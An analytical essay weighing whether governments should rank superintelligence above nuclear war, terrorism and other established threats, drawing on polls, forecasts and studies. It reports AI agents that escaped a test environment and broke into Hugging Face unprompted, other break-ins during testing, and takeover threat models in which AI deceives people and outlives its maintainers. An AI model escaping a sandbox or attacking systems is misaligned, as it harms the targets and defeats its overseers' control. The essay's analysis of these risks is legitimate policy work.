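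Practitioners in the think tank's survey and researchers in the university's both put deliberate misuse by other people first, at 72 percent and 10.6 percent respectively. The gap comes largely from the format, since practitioners could choose three answers from a list, while most researchers wrote down one worry. The list probably had an even larger effect on how often people named the fear of ceding agency to machines, which 39 percent of practitioners selected and about 1 percent of researchers raised unprompted. The two groups also do different jobs, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

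### What the public fears

The Munich Security Index puts old and new threats on one list of 32 risks, including terrorism, the use of nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI and several individual countries. The 2026 edition surveyed representative samples of about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, according to Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026). It gives equal weight to five questions about each risk. People in the G7, a group of rich democracies, ranked cyberattacks first for the second year running, ahead of an economic crisis and enemy disinformation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* (2026).

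The public in those countries ranks one information technology above terrorism and nuclear weapons. AI is not in the top three, though concern about AI and autonomous robots has risen twelve places in five years, according to the trade site Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy*. In Brazil, India, China and South Africa, people worried most about climate change.

Public rankings can change quickly. Russia was the G7's 15th greatest concern in 2021, its first in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and its fourth in 2023, according to Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024). Fear of a nuclear attack followed a similar path. Russia's arsenal hardly changed in those years, so people were responding to what Russia did and how much they heard about it. They had good reason to worry more in 2022, but it is less clear why Russia should have dropped to fourth a year later, when the war was still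 going on. GZERO Media (2026) reported that the United States was the risk that rose most across nearly all of the G7 in the index's latest edition.

A technology that has not caused a famous disaster is therefore likely to rank low with the public, however dangerous it is, and could jump to the top within weeks if it causes one. The Munich fieldwork ended in November 2025, before the AI break-ins and software emergencies of 2026.

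Americans are uneasy about AI. In July 2026 YouGov found that 63 percent thought it was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, though someone could think it was advancing too quickly and still worry far more about nuclear war. In a 2025 Gallup poll, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43 percent thought it very likely (Semafor, *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*, 2025). The question combined a hostile state with a new technology, so the answers can't show which of the two people feared.

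## What is the case for putting superintelligence first?

People who want governments to put superintelligence first argue that it may arrive soon, that it could give one state or company decisive power or escape human control, and that the harm could be permanent. They seldom claim that it is the greatest danger today, but they say that governments have to prepare before it arrives and that few people are working on this.

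Each of these claims depends on the one before it, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within fifteen years, a 50 percent chance that somebody then seizes power with it or loses control of it, and a 50 percent chance that the result is permanent. The chance of a permanent disaster is then 12.5 percent. Someone who put each step at 10 percent would get 0.1 percent, which is 125 times lower.

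### Superintelligence may arrive soon

The best recent evidence about timing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI is already helping to produce better AI, and the effect could compound. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no bottleneck holding progress back.

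The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measure, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gave 1.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the doubling would not be real.

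Outsiders can't settle whether the pace of AI development has changed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

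Faster progress is also not the same as superintelligence. Chan and Huamani reported that METR understood AI could not yet do major work on the central steps of model training entirely by itself. Anthropic has said that its Claude model can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Nobody knows whether that gap will close in a year or prove hard to close. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers expect a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control, while others see a mundane extension of existing software.

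Five days after METR's report came out, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

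Their methods gave similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those would affect nearly all of them.

A larger panel expects to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

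The definitions do not explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard, beating the very best experts rather than the 90th percentile, and still expects AI to meet it about two decades sooner.

Both groups have made mistakes. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project overestimated the speed of progress in 2025, which was measured at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised that figure to about 75 percent in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The project then underestimated the speed of progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that the project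 now infers from METR's report.

The case for priority does not depend on the earliest forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the technology arrives by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, which is within the period over which governments already plan submarines.

### It could give someone decisive power

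*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, treats superintelligence mainly as a quick way to invent weapons. It describes two kinds of military advantage that could result. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by using a cyberweapon that wrecks a whole country's infrastructure at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also cancel their nuclear deterrent, either by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down whatever its rivals fired. Gubrud imagined much the same advantages in 1997, but with assemblers in place of AI.

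*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why many weapons might arrive at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI improves through bigger training runs (about 4.5 times more computing a year), better algorithms (about 3 times) and improvements made after training (about 3 times). Multiplied together, these gains are equivalent to increasing computing more than thirtyfold every year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

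MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new biological weapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has yet imagined, all within a few years. Even if each were manageable alone, the same officials would have to deal with all of them at once.

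But a country still has to test and build what its AI invents. When METR (2025) studied a scenario in which a year's AI progress takes four months, experts disagreed about how much this would change the wider world. The leader also may not stay ahead for long, because Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself.

A short lead could still give a country a large advantage. If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, and the leader could deploy cyberweapons without building factories. This makes dominance below the nuclear level fairly plausible. A strategic monopoly is much less plausible, because the leader would have to trust untested weapons to find every nuclear-armed enemy submarine, and could lose cities if they missed one.

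### It could escape control

People could lose control of AI even if no one seeks power. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which detected and contained the attack. The agents had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI realized it, and by then someone had already told the FBI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

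This incident shows that AI agents can attack a real company without anyone ordering the attack, and that their developer may be slow to notice. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because an ordinary company stopped these agents.

Engineers can learn from failures like the Hugging Face incident as long as the failures are small and visible. Airliners became safe because investigators studied crashes, and a sceptic can argue that the incident should likewise make the next test safer. But people who fear superintelligence expect a more capable system to hide its failures, or its first serious failure to be too large to recover from. Practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey gave a median estimate of 33 percent for the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years.

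Current systems seem well short of that. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, though they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The harm could be permanent

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the best-known argument for ranking permanent disasters above all others. The argument starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and nearly all of human history may still lie ahead.

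Bostrom puts numbers on this. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, the future could hold about 10^16 human lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

or 100 million. Bostrom's rule of thumb, called "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It is a rule for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and Bostrom grants that there are other moral aims.

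Besides extinction, Bostrom counts as permanent harm futures in which humanity survives but never recovers, or reaches its full technological power and wastes it. A world government that used superintelligence to watch everyone could be one example. Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, lost a war or lost the army's loyalty, and a regime with machines for soldiers and police might avoid all three.

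The obvious objection is that a defense minister works for people who are alive. If only today's 8 billion people count, the same reduction in risk saves 80 expected lives instead of 100 million. Bostrom's calculation also assumes that creating a future life is worth as much as saving a present one, which many philosophers reject. James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon. Bostrom concedes that this kind of ethics has unsolved problems dealing with extremely small probabilities.

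But the objection works only against the version of the argument that relies on tiny probabilities. If a program could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million people alive today, and the minister would not need a theory about future generations to justify the program. The dispute therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone can make it less likely.

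Bostrom also warns against trusting reassuring estimates. Suppose analysts estimate the chance of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that their analysis is badly wrong, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times their estimate. This is good advice for people who dismiss superintelligence, but it applies equally to people confident that nuclear deterrence will hold.

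The ranking also depends on civilization being able to recover from nuclear war. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse. He may be right, but nobody has seen an industrial civilization do it. If the chance of recovery is lower than he supposes, nuclear war should rank higher.

### Preparation has to come first

Governments usually improve security after something goes wrong, as the United States did with airport screening after September 11. Bostrom argues that this approach fails when there is "no opportunity to learn from failure", so precautions against existential risk have to work the first time.

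MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some problems to arrive before better AI can help solve them, though they agree that it could solve others. A government that waits for better AI would also miss some opportunities. For instance, countries may be willing to share power while none of them knows who will get superintelligence first, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterward.

Early preparation can also go wrong. A ministry that built defenses against molecular assemblers in 2002 would have wasted its money. Bostrom warns that people could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, expensive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy precautions could easily increase the total risk. His warning also applies to large new security programs that cite his work as justification.

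The best approach is to start with measures that would be useful under many forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centers among democratic countries, removing rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI, and building AI tools that help groups make decisions. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A government could build that capacity without committing to use it. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* provides evidence that supports the employees' claim of rapid progress toward automation, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up AI and what risks would follow.

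### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more aggressive kind of preparation. They argue that a government has reason to fear a rival's race for superintelligence because a rival that keeps control of the system can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. They therefore expect governments to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close. Governments could secretly disrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on the data center or, as a last resort, bomb it.

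If every government expects this, none of them gains by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out which actions would bring which response, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is racing for dominance. They also want governments to track advanced chips to keep them away from terrorists, and to make more of the chips at home.

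The comparison with nuclear weapons has serious problems. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, while a government practicing sabotage has to strike before anything has happened, based on its guess about how far a rival has got. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still could not say whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign spy service would usually know less, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Progress may also come in many small steps at several companies, leaving no single push for a government to stop.

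Sabotage also tends only to delay a program. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke. Bombing did far more damage to Iran's program, but it left inspectors knowing less about what remained. A country that lost a data center could rebuild underground, and copies of its models and methods could survive elsewhere.

The threat may also be hard to believe, because bombing an American or Chinese data center would be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate even if the building stood in an empty desert. Leaders who doubted the threat could keep racing, while those who believed it would have a reason to strike first.

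Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that data centers are large and fragile, and that a government could start with small, deniable acts. A few months' delay might be enough to start negotiations. Their proposal makes most sense as a temporary brake between two governments that already watch each other closely. It would not provide the kind of stability that missile submarines provided during the Cold War, because an AI project can recover from damage far more easily than a country can recover from nuclear destruction.

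### Few people work on it

Bostrom complained in 2013 that academics had written remarkably little about existential risk. Part of his explanation was economic. A country that reduces the risk of extinction pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, most of which goes to other countries and future generations. Each country therefore does less than would be best for all of them. He also said new money might go to smaller risks that established researchers already know how to study.

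The complaint understates how much attention AI now gets. The White House has a task force, MI5 has a center, and AI companies employ their own safety researchers. But much of the official effort is about staying ahead of China or stopping hackers. METR's investigation at Anthropic, probably the closest look outsiders have had at whether AI is speeding up its own development, took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. By comparison, the United States spends about $95 billion a year on its nuclear forces.

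The comparison is unfair in one respect, because submarines cost more than analysts. Work on controlling superintelligence may also not yet have many good uses for billions of dollars. There is still a strong case for adding a few hundred people to this work, which is much easier to accept than giving it first place in the whole security budget.

Some politicians now make this argument. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*. She wrote that countries had agreed on nuclear rules only after Hiroshima and must not wait for an AI equivalent. That history supports her warning about delay, but it also suggests that governments seldom accept limits on a weapon before they have seen what it does. Cooper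 wanted the United States and China to take part, but expected Washington to do less to uphold international rules than it used to.

Cooper (2026), *Britain's place in the new world order*, opens with war in Europe, a closed shipping strait, cyberattacks and people smugglers. It treats technological change as one part of a "perfect storm" that also includes economic coercion and climate change. Cooper did not say that AI was already the greatest challenge. She has since left the post.

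Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads a separate campaign through the group ControlAI for the British government to formally recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed reports that more than 125 UK lawmakers support it. If they all sit at Westminster, that is less than a tenth of Parliament. Recognition would have some practical effect if it made officials define the event they fear and estimate its likelihood, which the national risk register has not done for AI. Berger also wants heavy investment in Britain's own AI, because the country depends on American and Chinese models. That would reduce its dependence, but it could also add another competitor to the race she warns about.

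## What is the case for putting war, nuclear weapons and terrorism first?

Existing nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, while a disaster involving superintelligence depends on a technology that nobody has built yet. Nine countries have nuclear warheads, trained crews and plans for using them, and Russia and the United States keep many of their missiles ready to launch within minutes. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from one of these two countries to the other, and nobody can call it back after launch.

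Wars are also killing people now, including roughly 150,000 in battle in 2025. Someone who puts the established threats first can accept that AI may become more dangerous later and still think a government should deal first with disasters that could happen today.

The past offers some evidence about nuclear war, though not much. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the chance were 3.6 percent every year, the odds of such a long run would be only about one in twenty:

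(1 − 0.036)^81 ≈ 0.05

The record is therefore evidence against a risk that high, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 percent or 0.01 percent. Near misses suggest that the risk isn't negligible. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Superintelligence has no track record, so estimates of its danger rest almost entirely on argument.

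Governments also know some ways to reduce nuclear danger, whereas nobody has had a similar success against superintelligence. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads on their territory, and the United States helped pay to dismantle missiles and submarines. Under a separate deal, Russia turned 500 metric tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations.

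This argument is weaker for terrorism, which kills far fewer people than war. The main case for prioritizing terrorism is that groups that still want to attack can rebuild when counterterrorism pressure stops, as ISIS's predecessor did in Iraq. That risk is a good reason to keep funding counterterrorism but a poor reason to rank it first.

The main reply is that the largest danger is not necessarily the best place to spend the next dollar. The United States already spends heavily on its nuclear forces, and the cheap remedies of the 1990s depended on Moscow's cooperation. The last treaty has expired and no formal negotiations are under way, so few would accept extra money to dismantle warheads. The money could still pay for people to prepare the next agreement.

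### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it. The military quickly began to plan a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

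In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that politicians, journalists and the technology industry are so absorbed by rogue AI that they overlook how armed forces are using the AI they already have. The incident supports this well, because people were supervising the model throughout and the feared result was a clash between two nuclear powers, a long-standing danger.

Biddle goes too far in suggesting that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the military would have had to board the ship, China to respond with force, and the fighting to turn nuclear. Even then, according to most studies, some people would survive. The incident is also an odd reason to pay less attention to AI, since a government that studied only fleets and missiles would have missed the source of the false report.

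### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

The case for putting superintelligence first relies heavily on the risk of human extinction. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined how AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

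They examined three ways AI might kill everyone. The first was nuclear war, and they concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and scattered, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland or, as in RAND's 2024 assessment, to put enough soot into the atmosphere.

Disease came closer to causing human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but to cause extinction, AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The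 Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The last route was deliberately heating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to produce the gases on an enormous industrial scale without inspectors noticing.

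Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers were dead. But Vermeer makes the large concession that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

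The study gives mixed support to people who put nuclear weapons first. Vermeer calls nuclear war a more real and tangible concern than AI doom, but it was the route for which the team found no plausible way to cause extinction. Anyone who uses the study to dismiss AI as an extinction risk has to dismiss nuclear war as one too. Nuclear weapons can still rank first if a billion deaths count for nearly as much as eight billion, or if a nuclear catastrophe is much more likely than extinction from AI.

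*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaigning group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI smarter than RAND's researchers could use routes to extinction that they did not think of. It also argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had taken control could decide later what to do with people, and could keep those it needed for maintenance alive in the meantime.

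The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and was winning. An AI would need an equivalent force, or people willing to fight for it. But the objection shows that RAND set a very high threshold. A permanent takeover that left most people alive would be a disaster by almost anyone's standard, and the study was not designed to assess it.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by RAND researchers Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, who have begun to model how, even without an attack, people might lose their ability to shape the future by handing over one decision after another.

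### Old weapons and bad forecasts

The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that people wrongly judge technologies by when they were invented instead of by how much they are used. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses. It also built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and probably more forced laborers died making it than people died in its attacks. A ranking of weapons by novelty in 1944 would have put the V-2 near the top and left out the horse, although the German army depended on horses to move.

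Militaries still rely heavily on old weapons. Russia and Ukraine fought much of their war from trenches, firing artillery shells that a gunner of 1943 would recognize. The American land-based nuclear missile, the Minuteman III, entered service in 1970, and the newest B-52 bomber was built in 1962. On this view, the missiles and bombers of 2040 will mostly be ones that governments already own or have ordered.

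Forecasters have also predicted many revolutions that came late or not at all, including nanotechnology weapons and a cyber Pearl Harbor. In 1964 the writer Arthur C. Clarke told the BBC that computers were "complete morons" but would no longer be in another generation and would eventually out-think their makers. Vox's *No, AI is not the end of the world* recalls the prediction while arguing for a more realistic view of AI. Clarke was clearly too early, but after the progress of 2026, his claim that computers would out-think their makers no longer looks silly.

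Sceptics have made bad forecasts as well. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* stated that language models showed "no signs" of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023. About a year later METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Forecasts about established threats have also been wrong, including Kennedy's fear of 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Such a poor record is a reason to distrust predicted dates, including reassuring ones.

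Edgerton's pattern also has exceptions, and in security the exceptions may matter most. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. A defense planner in 1938 who expected the next war to be fought with familiar weapons would have been right about nearly all of them but would have missed nuclear weapons, which now top the list of conventional geopolitical threats. Drones are a smaller, more recent exception. By 2025 Ukrainian commanders attributed most battlefield casualties to drones, which had mattered much less three years earlier.

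Old weapons may also become ineffective if conditions change. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the current American defense program, designed before capable AI existed, cannot by itself protect the country from the threats AI makes possible. All three work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, so they have no obvious reason to play down such weapons. But one works in the lab's National Security AI Office, which would presumably benefit if the government accepted their argument.

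*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) takes a middle position. It finds that no past technology caused a complete break in history. Printing, steam power and the internet all disrupted societies, which then adapted. Its examples also include nuclear weapons, but societies adapted to those through deterrence and treaties, and ordinary life went on alongside a danger that could end civilization. AI could follow that path and still deserve a high priority.

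### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly and remain governable. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they count electricity as a normal technology too. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

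On this argument, a new technology takes effect in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then develop products that use it, people adopt those products, and institutions reorganize to benefit from them. Each stage can only go so fast, and faster invention does little to speed up institutional change.

Electric power is the historical model for AI. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganize the work and train people differently. AI seemed to be following a similar course in August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

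The need for safety slows the spread of AI further. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because they can't safely learn through repeated crashes. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted from cases like this that AI would keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

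If they are right, governments have years to adjust their laws, and war can remain a higher priority than superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes nearly every step of this argument. It denies that advanced AI will diffuse slowly or face strict speed limits, and it objects to setting risks aside because they are speculative or not immediate enough.

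The theory never depended on AI progress stalling, so the new capabilities of 2026 damage it less than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, they complained that readers were coming round to their view for the wrong reason. By the same logic, one impressive model shouldn't lead readers to reject it. Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, still cited average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 percent.

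The events of 2026 weakened the original essay's argument more than advances in AI capabilities did. The essay argued that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment rather than its development, so the pace of research was not directly relevant. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer was involved, and Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins during testing. Slow adoption by institutions does not protect against a system that escapes during testing.

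The false report about the Chinese ship counts against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. They seem to have overestimated how long people would wait for AI to become dependable before using it for high-stakes tasks. Few tasks have higher stakes than telling a navy which ship is carrying nuclear parts, and an analyst used a language model for it. Narayanan and Kapoor did expect the failure itself. They have long stressed the gap between what AI can do and how dependably it does it, and the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by them and others that proposes measuring the two separately.

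The follow-up essay also concedes that slow adoption holds back companies and governments but not attackers, who can do harm without waiting for any institution to change. For misuse, it therefore relies on what it calls resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover. It calls for helping hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their software, and for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. It notes that programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and that defenders learned to use them.

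These measures are sensible, and most would also help against human attackers who don't use AI. But they require Congress to fund them and many agencies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on this is underwhelming. Ordinary government may be able to handle AI but still be unlikely to do so in time.

### What the intelligence agencies expect

American intelligence agencies have sounded calmer about AI than the companies that build it. In his essay *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (September 14, 2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein argues that the agencies are basically right. He collected three sentences about the dangers of AI from the 2026 threat assessment and pointed out that none mentions extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising. On this reading, the agencies think AI magnifies existing threats.

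Klippenstein also cites a Department of Homeland Security assessment that lists five worries about AI: disinformation, cybercrime, radicalization, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and tampering with AI's own safety controls. Most of these problems are older than AI. Propaganda, for example, has become faster and cheaper to produce, but it is not a new threat.

The documents only weakly support such a broad conclusion. The agencies published the threat assessment in March, four months before the Hugging Face break-in. It mainly covers the year ahead, so it would not include a disaster that analysts feared for 2032. The Homeland Security report, which Klippenstein calls the most recent, dates from September 2024. None of the five concerns it lists describes the break-in well, since the agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

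On June 22, 2026, a partnership of agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already warned that AI might overwhelm the cyber defenses of governments and businesses within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Olivia Shen, quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, took the warning to mean that breaches will happen and organizations should prepare now. Like Klippenstein's three sentences, the warning is about hacking, but it makes the threat sound far more urgent. In October the head of MI5 went beyond hacking and spoke of an actor smarter than people.

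### Threat inflation, then and now

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Frightened people can do this sincerely. The best test is to compare a specific claim with what people later found.

Claims about terrorism after 2001 often exaggerated how many more attackers were waiting. In 2002, intelligence reports put the number of trained al-Qaeda operatives inside the United States at between 2,000 and 5,000. But in a secret 2005 report, the FBI acknowledged that it had not found a single true sleeper cell, as the political scientist John Mueller has pointed out. Al-Qaeda was still a real enemy that had killed nearly 3,000 people.

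Warnings about AI have a mixed record so far. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack is known, though Amodei said only that AI could make one possible. The agencies' warning in June 2026 seems to have held up better, because AI agents broke into a company the next month, though not on the scale the agencies described.

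Nobody can run this test on the largest claim. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance of AI exterminating humanity above 10 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. A critic can fairly say that the evidence does not establish Hubinger's estimate, though the same is true of a much lower one, such as 0.1 percent.

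### Calling something a security threat

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out securitization theory, which describes what happens when people accept such a warning. Someone with authority declares that something people value, such as their country, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would have blocked. The theory applies to real threats as well as imaginary ones. Its founders generally preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics when possible.

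Three days after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the authorization of force that presidents still rely on, with one vote against. The president secretly allowed the National Security Agency to monitor some communications without warrants, and the CIA tortured prisoners. The Hoover Institution describes American intelligence agencies as having become "hardwired to fight terrorism", which suggests that an emergency can shape an institution for a long time.

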